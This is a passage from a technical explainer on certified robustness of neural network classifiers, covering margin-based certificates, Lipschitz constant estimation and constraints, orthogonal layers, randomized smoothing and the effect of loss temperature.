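To prove this, let u be the change in the representation. Class y's lead over class j changes by (W_y − W_j) · u, which has absolute value at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ ‖u‖₂. If this bound is smaller than the original lead for every other class j, class y still has the highest score. Exact equality can produce a tie.

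In the three-class example, the representation (2, 0.5) gives scores of 2, 0.5 and −2. The predicted class leads class 2 by 1.5 and their rows are √2 apart, so the limit on movement for class 2 is 1.5/√2, or 1.06. It leads class 3 by 4 and their rows are 2 apart, so the limit for class 3 is 2. The representation can therefore move by up to 1.06, the smaller limit, in any direction without changing the prediction. The perturbation moved it by only 0.36. The margin and the head's spectral norm alone give a limit of 1.5/(√2 × √2), or 0.75, which is also larger than 0.36.

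The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose a head has the rows (1, 0) for "dog", (0.9, 0) for "wolf" and (0, 1) for "ostrich", and the representation is (5, 0). The scores are 5, 4.5 and 0. "Wolf" is 0.5 behind "dog", but their rows are so similar that the representation would have to move by 5 to close the gap. "Ostrich" is 5 behind, but a movement of 3.54 is enough to bring it level. The limit from the margin and the spectral norm would be 0.26, about 13 times smaller than 3.54.

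Nern and colleagues tested their condition on the same six combinations of encoder and task as their bound on the loss:

| Encoder | Task | Accuracy under attack | Inputs that met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
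| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every input that met the condition withstood the attack, as the theorem predicts, but many others withstood it too. Inputs that met the condition made up about two thirds of those that withstood the attack for the ImageNet encoder on Intel Image, a third for the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, and almost none for the ImageNet encoder on CIFAR-10.

A better analysis of the head would not help much, because the right-hand side of the condition is already the exact distance from the representation to the nearest decision boundary. As with the bound on the loss, the condition is loose because the representation's largest movement may not be in a harmful direction.

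The inputs that met the condition don't have certificates in the strict sense either, because Nern and colleagues again measured the movement of the representation with a PGD attack. If the attack had missed much larger movements, some vulnerable inputs would probably have met the condition. None did, which is mild evidence that the attack didn't miss such movements. A real certificate would need a proven limit on the movement, such as the encoder's Lipschitz constant times ε.

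They also suggest that most inputs meeting the condition would withstand an attack twice as strong. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, 11.3% of inputs met the condition in this second experiment, and 18.4% withstood the doubled attack. These percentages don't prove the claim, because the overlap between the two groups isn't given. The claim is plausible, since inputs far from a boundary should tend both to meet the condition and to withstand the attack. Only 6.6% of inputs withstood an attack three times as strong, so at most 58% of those that met the condition could have withstood it.

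### Certified robust accuracy

A certificate belongs to one input, and a classifier needs a score for a whole test set. Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. In the 2-norm, these two requirements reduce to one. The certified radius is at least ε when the margin is at least √2 · L · ε, and any input with a positive margin has the correct label. Leaving out exact ties, this gives

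certified robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with margin > √2 · L · ε

Brau and colleagues derive this formula, in which the margin always refers to the correct class. Suppose L = 1 and four test images have margins of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5. The first three have certified radii of 1.41, 0.64 and 0.21, and the classifier gets the fourth wrong. The certified robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy, and falls to 50% at ε = 0.25 and 25% at ε = 1.

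On a given test set, the true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. It lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under any particular attack. It can be higher than the certified accuracy because an input without a certificate may still be robust, and lower than the accuracy under one attack because another attack might succeed on more inputs. Finding the exact value is much harder. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a single prediction is robust at a given ε is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The certificate, by contrast, takes one run of the model once L is known.

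The formula also shows why a large margin alone does not guarantee a stable prediction. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The first, an ordinary 56-layer network called ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the image. The second is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its certified radius is about 0.24, so its margin is only about 0.34. But the ResNet's margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its prediction is less stable than the second network's.

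The margin falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, an average rate of about 146. It can shrink at a rate of at most √2 · L, so the ResNet's Lipschitz constant L must be at least 103. Fazlyab and colleagues explain such cases in general by noting that standard losses reward a large margin in the scores. A network can achieve one by making its scores change very steeply near the boundary, without moving the boundary further from the data.

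Both distances are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.07 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by about a third of a brightness step, where 255 steps cover the full range. A perturbation of length 0.24 changes each by about one step.

With two classes, a certificate equals the true distance to the boundary if the lead of one class over the other equals that distance. The distance function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, but a 1-Lipschitz function can have a shorter one. Wherever the lead grows more slowly than the distance, the certificate is too small. Brau and colleagues describe "signed distance classifiers", which are designed to have a gradient of length 1 so that the certified radius matches the smallest successful perturbation.

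### What a certificate leaves out

A certified radius guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently mistakes a dog for an ostrich, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every picture within the radius. Certified robust accuracy excludes such mistakes, but it can only be measured on a test set with known labels. When the classifier is in use, the correct label is unknown, and a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius.

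In the extreme case, a classifier ignores its input, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and its predictions never change. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it has a certified robust accuracy of 10% at every radius. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* notes that its method approaches such constant functions when the user asks for too large a radius.

Stability can also be undesirable when a perturbation changes what the picture shows. Hein and Andriushchenko perturbed a handwritten "1" until each of several networks changed its prediction. A network with ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed its prediction at a perturbation length of 1.2, when the digit was still clearly a "1". A network they had trained for robustness changed its prediction to "8" only at 2.6. By then the digit was on the border between a "1" and an "8", and they considered the new prediction correct.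 A certified radius of 3 for this image would have been a fault, since it would have required the network to predict "1" for pictures of an "8".

The certificate also depends on its norm, which may be a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 hardly alters its appearance, but the change has a 2-norm of 2.8, more than ten times the radius of 0.24 in the example above. The ∞-norm attacks at 8/255 from the previous section can produce changes with a 2-norm of up to 1.74, also far outside that radius. A 2-norm radius above 1, however, rules out every attack that changes a single pixel of a grayscale image, because no pixel can change by more than 1.

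The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between two methods. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* reports a median 2-norm radius of 1.02, which guarantees stability only for ∞-norm changes of up to 0.036, since changing all 784 pixels by that much gives a 2-norm of about 1.02. An earlier method by Kolter and Wong certified an ∞-norm radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of inputs with the same network design, so it is clearly better in the ∞-norm. But that guarantees a 2-norm radius of only 0.1, because the whole perturbation can be in one pixel, and the newer method's median 2-norm radius is about ten times as large.

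These norms don't make sense for some kinds of data, such as text. A sentence has no pixel values to add up, and replacing one word can reverse its meaning. The proof needs only a distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the scores change with that distance, so Brau and colleagues point to work on text that measures distance by counting edits. The resulting certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same for up to a certain number of edits.

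Finally, the proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. The software may also underestimate L, for instance by stopping an iterative calculation too early, which makes every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known certification method. The code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that distance.

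## How is the Lipschitz constant of a network computed or kept small?

A certified radius is a margin divided by L, an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If L is far above the true constant, the radius is too small to be useful, and if L is below it, the certificate may be false. L can be found by analyzing a trained network, or the network can be designed so that its constant has a small, known bound from the start.

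The simplest analysis multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. ReLU has a constant of 1, so for a network of matrices and ReLUs the result is the product of the matrices' spectral norms. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) extended the calculation to any network that standard deep-learning software can differentiate.

The product can be far too large even with two layers. Consider a function of one number t that is flat below 0 and then zigzags, rising and falling with a slope of 1 or −1. Ten ReLU units can produce it:

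f(t) = ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(t − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(t − 9)

The zigzag network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer is a column of ten ones, with a spectral norm of √10, and the second is the row (1, −2, 2, …, −2), with a spectral norm of √37. The product of these norms is 19.2. We can double a unit's input weight and halve its output weight without changing the function, but no such rescaling brings the product below 19. Each extra turn in the zigzag adds about 2 to the product without changing the true constant.

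Trained networks show the same problem. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on inputs of only two numbers, so that a grid search could find the steepest slope almost exactly:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is exact only if each layer's most stretched output direction lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLUs can improve the alignment only slightly by switching units off. For two random directions in a very wide layer, even the best choice of units gives an alignment of only 1/π, or about 0.32. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's method, accounts for this by analyzing each pair of neighboring layers together. For AlexNet, it lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million, which is still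 too large to be useful. For wide layers, it relies on a greedy search that can miss the worst case, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay on, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over all the on/off patterns that can occur. Take a network that simply adds up its hidden units:

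f(x) = Σₖ ReLU(wₖ · x)

If a two-layer ReLU network sums the outputs of its hidden units, its gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors wₖ of the units that are on. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector we can make by adding up some of the wₖ. With 50 units, there are about 10¹⁵ possible selections. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

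Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under standard assumptions, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves a stronger result for three-layer networks, ruling out a guarantee within any fixed factor, however large. The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether a two-layer network ever gives a positive output. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is zero if the output is never positive, and positive otherwise. An estimate within any fixed factor of the true constant would tell these cases apart and so solve the original problem.

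The same work shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption in complexity theory, the running time for two-layer networks has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the input dimension. All of these results concern the worst case, so some methods may still do well on many real networks.

### Semidefinite and local bounds

LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives much tighter limits than the product of norms. It starts from a simple fact about ReLU. If a unit's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some amount Δv between 0 and Δz, and so

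Δv (Δz − Δv) ≥ 0

Suppose we can find a number ρ and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit such that, for every possible Δx and Δv,

ρ ‖Δx‖₂² − ‖Δf‖₂² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δvᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δvᵢ)

The right-hand side is never negative for a real network, so ‖Δf‖₂ is at most √ρ ‖Δx‖₂ and √ρ is a valid L. The condition is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. This is a semidefinite constraint, and standard software can find the smallest ρ that satisfies it.

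The absolute value function is small enough to do by hand. We can write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a column (1, −1) followed by a row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. With ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the LipSDP condition minus the right side simplifies to

(Δx − Δv₁ + Δv₂)²

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives the true constant, 1.

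On the zigzag, LipSDP gives 10, about half the product but still ten times the true constant. It treats each unit separately and doesn't use the order in which the units switch on as t grows. The 10 corresponds to switching on all five units with negative output weights and none of the others, which never happens.

Accurate bounds take a lot of computation because the matrix in the constraint has a row for every hidden unit, which makes it very large for a modern network. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the constraint into an equivalent collection of smaller ones, which saves the most time in deep networks and loses no accuracy. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods of this family as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

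Local bounds use the fact that some units cannot switch near a given input. At t = 2.5 on the zigzag, the first three units are on, the rest are off, and none switches within a distance of 0.5, so the slope there is exactly 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Local bounds must be recalculated for every input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) derives local bounds for each layer and combines them using a method that remains practical for large networks.

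Sampling takes less computation but does not guarantee an upper bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates a local constant from gradients at randomly chosen points near the input. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that such an estimate can be too low, because the sample may miss the steepest point.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the Lipschitz constant small, so computing the constant exactly would not make an ordinary network robust. This is the main reason to build a limit on the constant into the network.

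### A penalty toward orthogonal weights

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest of its singular values, which are the radii of the ellipse that the matrix makes from a disk of radius 1. Researchers usually aim for orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. Their singular values are all 1, so they leave the length of every vector unchanged and don't weaken any part of the signal.

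Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent on this penalty alone replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), as Brau and colleagues show. This is the first-order form of a procedure by Björck and Bowie from 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each singular value s becomes s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.8 goes to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997.

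During training, the classification loss moves the weight matrices away from orthogonality again, and running the orthogonalization procedure to convergence after every update would take too long. The matrices therefore end up only close to orthogonal. Small deviations multiply across layers, so if 50 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is about 11.5. Certifying such a network still requires measuring the norms after training.

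### Formulas that always give a valid layer

A parameterization removes this uncertainty. The optimizer changes a free matrix θ, and the layer uses Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula whose result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, if θ has rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), its spectral norm is 5.83, but the spectral norm of Φ(θ) is still at most 1.

Spectral normalization divides θ by its spectral norm. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding column of θᵀθ. Here, θᵀθ has rows (13, 13) and (13, 26), so the divisors are √26 and √39.

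The Cayley transform and the exponential map first compute A = θ − θᵀ, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). A is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. The exponential map then adds up the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which gives a rotation by 1 radian. The Cayley transform, in the form that Luo and colleagues use, avoids the infinite series:

(I + ½A)(I − ½A)⁻¹

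For this A, the result has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). To check that it is orthogonal, note that each row has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and that the product of the two rows is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. LOT, another method, uses the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ. These are all the results:

| Formula | First row | Second row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | (0.51, 0.17) | (0.34, 0.86) | 1 and 0.38 |
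| AOL | (0.59, 0.16) | (0.39, 0.80) | 1 and 0.41 |
| Cayley | (0.60, −0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | 1 and 1 |
| Exponential | (0.54, −0.84) | (0.84, 0.54) | 1 and 1 |
| LOT | (0.99, −0.12) | (0.12, 0.99) | 1 and 1 |

All five layers are safe to use, but spectral normalization and AOL shrink one direction to about 40% of its length. Ten such layers could shrink a signal by a factor of about 10,000 if it lay along the weak direction of every layer. In practice, training reduces this problem for AOL, because its layers become nearly orthogonal by the end, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt*.

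The diagonal of θ has no effect on the Cayley and exponential maps because it cancels in θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, these maps produce only rotations, and the Cayley transform can't produce a rotation of exactly 180 degrees. BRO (block reflector orthogonal) layers instead use I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which is a reflection. If θ is the single column (1, 2), the resulting matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6).

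SLL layers include the activation function in the formula:

x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b)

Here D is a diagonal matrix containing the column sums from AOL. The layer has a residual connection, meaning it subtracts a correction from its input. The layer is nonlinear, but its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

Formulas for small matrices don't directly control convolutions, the standard layers for images, because a convolution slides a filter across the picture. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and the Cayley transform or LOT can then make each of these matrices orthogonal. Each such layer has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training. For ordinary matrices, the formula adds no computation after training, because the software can compute Φ(θ) once and store it.

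### Training directly on the orthogonal matrices

Hu and colleagues keep the weight matrices of LipNeXt orthogonal without using the formula Φ. The matrices start out orthogonal, and every update moves them to other orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would break this constraint, so the optimizer keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, turns it into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and replaces W with W exp(Δ). The new matrix is orthogonal because W and exp(Δ) both are.

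Computing a matrix exponential at every step takes a lot of computation, but Δ is tiny when a large network trains with a small learning rate. Hu and colleagues therefore approximate the exponential with I + Δ + Δ²/2 for the smallest updates and include one or two more terms for larger ones, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

The quadratic term keeps the spectral norm close to 1. Suppose each update rotates a 2×2 matrix by 0.03 radians. Multiplying by I + Δ alone stretches every vector by a factor of 1.00045, so over 10,000 steps the norm would grow from 1 to about 90. With the quadratic term, each step stretches vectors by only about one part in ten million, and the norm grows by about 0.1% over the same 10,000 steps. LipNeXt also replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data, which removes the accumulated error.

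No known method moves a convolution filter along the corresponding surface, so LipNeXt doesn't use convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if it has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the picture and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position in each direction and mixes the features at each position with orthogonal matrices. This design let Hu and colleagues train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

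### What norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent

In principle, a network can separate the classes even if its Lipschitz constant is kept small. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show that if examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some Lipschitz function classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the 2-norm, which would allow a radius of 2.29. However, their function memorizes the examples and would do badly on new ones.

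Limiting each layer separately restricts a network more than limiting its overall Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues proved that in any ReLU network that computes |x|, the product of the layers' ∞-norms is at least 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their proof adds up all the changes in a function's slope along a line and the sizes of the slopes at the two ends. This sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|, and at most 2k for a network whose norms multiply to k. A network whose product is limited to 1 can therefore represent only a flattened version of |x|, and the restriction is more severe for functions that turn more often.

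Their extension to the 2-norm relies on the false claim that a matrix's spectral norm is never more than its ∞-norm. The column (1, −1) from their own network for |x| is a counterexample, with a spectral norm of √2 and an ∞-norm of 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) give a correct proof for the 2-norm in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backward, so no layer can shorten it either. A ReLU that is off sets part of the gradient to zero, so every unit that affects the output must always be on, which makes the network linear.

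This pressure also affects real networks. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with the Lipschitz constant limited to 10, but the steepest slope they found on the training data was only about 8. In the worst case, around 10% of the units were on for every image, so they acted as linear functions on the data.

Their remedy is a different activation function, GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the numbers in each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it never shortens the gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly in three steps:

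x → (x, −x)/√2 → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → |x|

The first and last steps are matrices with a spectral norm of 1, and the middle step puts the larger number of the pair first. In a harder test, Anil and colleagues trained seven-layer networks to approximate a cone with slope 1 over 512 inputs, using an objective whose best possible value is 1. Networks with ReLU reached 0.49, those that sorted in pairs reached 0.88, and those that sorted the entire layer reached 1.00.

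They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a bounded region. However, the proof limits the ∞-norm of most weight matrices. Their paper left open whether the result also holds when every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the constraint most certified networks use.

Residual connections offer a way to keep ReLU. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

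x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂²

With a one-dimensional input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The layer's matrix of partial derivatives is I − τWᵀSW, where S is diagonal and contains a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. I − τWᵀSW is symmetric, and the limit on τ keeps its eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the residual connection lets the gradient pass around a ReLU that is off.

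Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Their first theorem puts no separate limit on the initial matrix and requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. The theorem doesn't cover existing networks of this type, whose initial matrix has a norm of 1. A second theorem limits every part of the network and requires only three more units per layer than there are inputs, but it applies to a new design with additional matrices between the residual layers.

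Both theorems concern a single output, but most classifiers need one score per class. We could train a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, but the difference between two scores could then have a constant of 2 instead of √2, which would make the certified radius about 29% smaller for the same margin.

### Attention and text

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes one vector per token and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights are the softmax of dot products between the vectors, so the vectors determine both the values being averaged and their weights.

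Suppose that each token in a self-attention layer is a single number, every weight matrix equals 1, and the tokens are 0, a and −a. The dot products with the first token are all zero, so its attention weights are all one third and the first output is 0. If we move the first token slightly, the attention weights shift toward a or −a, and the output moves (1 + 2a²)/3 times as far as the token did. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

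If no token can be larger than some R, the constant is finite, but the example shows that it can grow with the square of R. Layer normalization, the usual way to limit token size, has no global Lipschitz constant either. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can amplify small changes without limit as the entries become nearly equal.

Brau and colleagues describe several modified forms of attention. In 2021, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih made the attention layer Lipschitz by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance, but their bound gets worse with longer sequences. LipsFormer, from 2023, replaces every problematic part of the transformer. It uses cosine similarity instead of dot products, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and gives less weight to each layer's contribution. As of 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no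 transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. LipNeXt borrows other ideas from recent transformer-like models but replaces attention with shifts.

For text, the certificates measured in edits come from Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), who use a version of the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They bound how much each layer's output can change per edit and multiply the bounds as usual. Only whole edits are possible, so a radius of 1.4 protects against one edit and 0.9 protects against none. Brau and colleagues call this work a first step.

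### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier Lipschitz, including a transformer, without requiring any analysis of its layers. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on them, and returns the class predicted most often.

Let p be the probability that the original classifier chooses a certain class under this noise. Let Ψ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so that Ψ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. For any original classifier, Ψ⁻¹(p) is a function of the input with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the 2-norm. In the worst case, the region where the classifier chooses the class ends at a flat boundary, a distance of σΨ⁻¹(p) away. Moving a distance r straight toward that boundary lowers Ψ⁻¹(p) by exactly r/σ, which is the most the Lipschitz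 constant allows.

If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the gap between their transformed probabilities can close at a rate of at most 2/σ. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay fixed, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognize, which brings the probabilities closer together.

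The exact probabilities are unknown, so the software estimates them from a sample of votes and uses a cautious lower limit for p_A. The certificate therefore holds only at a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises to 1.91, so even in the best case, a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about 55%.

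The guarantee also covers only the voting procedure, and the original classifier may remain as fragile as before. Voting requires extra runs on every input, while a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant needs only one.

### When the software gets the constant wrong

The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, tends to make L too low, which produces false certificates. It multiplies a starting vector by MᵀM, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns toward the direction that M stretches most, and the length of M times the vector approaches the spectral norm from below. The two-class head from the beginning has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and a spectral norm of 3. Starting from (1, 0) gives estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Starting from (1, −1) gives an estimate of 1 at every step in exact arithmetic, which would make the certified radii three times too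 large. Programs normally start from a random vector, which makes this failure very unlikely, but stopping early still gives a value that is too low. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 20 layers inflates every radius by about 22%.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly squares MᵀM and takes the matching root of the result's Frobenius norm. For the same head, the Frobenius norm of M itself is 3.16, and the next two estimates are 3.009 and 3.0001. Apart from rounding errors, every estimate is an upper bound, so stopping early is safe. Stopping the Björck procedure early is also safe if the singular values start between 0 and 1, because s(3 − s²)/2 then never exceeds 1.

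Mistakes in the code can be harder to notice than an early stop. Tobler, Syeda and Murray responded in 2025 by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that a program meets its specification. While doing so, they found the flaws in GloRo's code. Brau and colleagues add that checking the certifier may not be enough for networks such as LipNeXt, which trains in reduced precision to save time. Its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the system, including in the steps that keep its matrices orthogonal.

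## How does the choice of training loss trade accuracy against robustness?

A guaranteed Lipschitz constant makes a network's certificates valid, but their size depends on the margins the network learns in training. Lipschitz-constrained networks have a reputation for low accuracy. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that this comes partly from the usual training loss and not from the constraint itself.

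Dividing all of a trained network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1. This rescaling changes neither the predictions nor the perturbations that can flip them. So a network with a constant of 1 can make any set of decisions that an ordinary network can.

The argument also holds when every layer has its own limit. In a ReLU network, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, and adjusting the biases to match, only rescales the scores. Huster et al. and Anil et al. showed that ReLU networks with such limits can't compute |x|, but they can compute |x|/2, and |x|/2 − 1/2 has the same sign as |x| − 1 everywhere. However, the rescaling reduces the certified radius. At x = 2, the boundary is at a distance of 1, but the halved score certifies a radius of only 0.5.

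Béthune and colleagues tested the claim by giving the images in CIFAR-100 random labels, which a network can only memorize. A small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 99.96% accuracy on these training images. With the real CIFAR-10 labels and a tuned loss, a small convolutional network without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout reached 88.2% on held-out images. Both figures measure accuracy on unperturbed images, and settings that favor accuracy can leave very few inputs with a useful robustness certificate.

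### Why the loss matters more when scores cannot grow

An ordinary network can reduce its cross-entropy just by enlarging its scores. For the loss to approach zero on two inputs with different labels, the distance between their scores must grow without limit. The distance between the inputs is fixed, so the network's Lipschitz constant also grows without limit. In an experiment on MNIST, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew about fivefold over 25 passes through the training data, while accuracy stayed around 99%.

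A network with a constant of 1 can't do this. Consider a classifier with a single score f(x), which is positive for "dog" and negative for "ostrich", and let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for ostriches. The certified radius is the absolute value of f(x). If a picture of a dog and one of an ostrich are a distance of 1 apart, their scores can differ by at most 1. When both predictions are right, the two certified radii add up to at most 1, so a larger radius for one picture lowers the limit on the radius for the other.

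An even split gives each picture a radius of 0.5. With a temperature τ, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−τyf)). At τ = 1 each picture has a high loss, 0.474, even though both predictions are right and no classifier could put the boundary further from both pictures. At τ = 10 the same classifier has a loss of only 0.007 on each picture.

Multiplying the scores by τ inside the loss has the same effect on training as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. An ordinary network can make up for a low temperature by growing its weights, but a constrained one can't, so the default of τ = 1 becomes a real restriction. The temperature also changes which inputs have the most influence on training:

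| Input | τ | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, yf = 0.5 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Correct, yf = 0.5 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.067 |
| Wrong, yf = −0.1 | 1 | 0.744 | 0.525 |
| Wrong, yf = −0.1 | 10 | 1.313 | 7.311 |

At τ = 1, the mistake has only 1.4 times the influence of the correct prediction, so much of the training still goes toward enlarging a margin that is already positive. At τ = 10, the mistake has 109 times the influence.

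The temperature τ can determine whether the network learns an unusual example. Suppose nine dogs sit at one point and a single ostrich sits at a distance of 1 from them. At τ = 1, the best score function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives the dogs 2.34 and the ostrich 1.34, so the ostrich is misclassified as a dog. At τ = 10, it gives the dogs 0.61 and the ostrich −0.39, and all ten are classified correctly. The ostrich's classification changes at τ = ln 17, or about 2.8. The dogs' certified radius is nearly four times as large at τ = 1 as at τ = 10, but one of the ten examples is misclassified.

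### The two limits of the temperature

A high enough temperature τ removes every training error, provided that no two inputs with different labels coincide. Suppose there are n training inputs and any two with different labels are at least d apart. Some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 then classifies them all correctly with scores of size at least d/2, so its average loss is below e^(−τd/2). A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, which adds at least (ln 2)/n to the average. Once e^(−τd/2) is smaller than this, the function with the lowest loss among those with a constant of 1 classifies every training input correctly. With 1,000 inputs and d = 1, any τ above 14.6 is enough.

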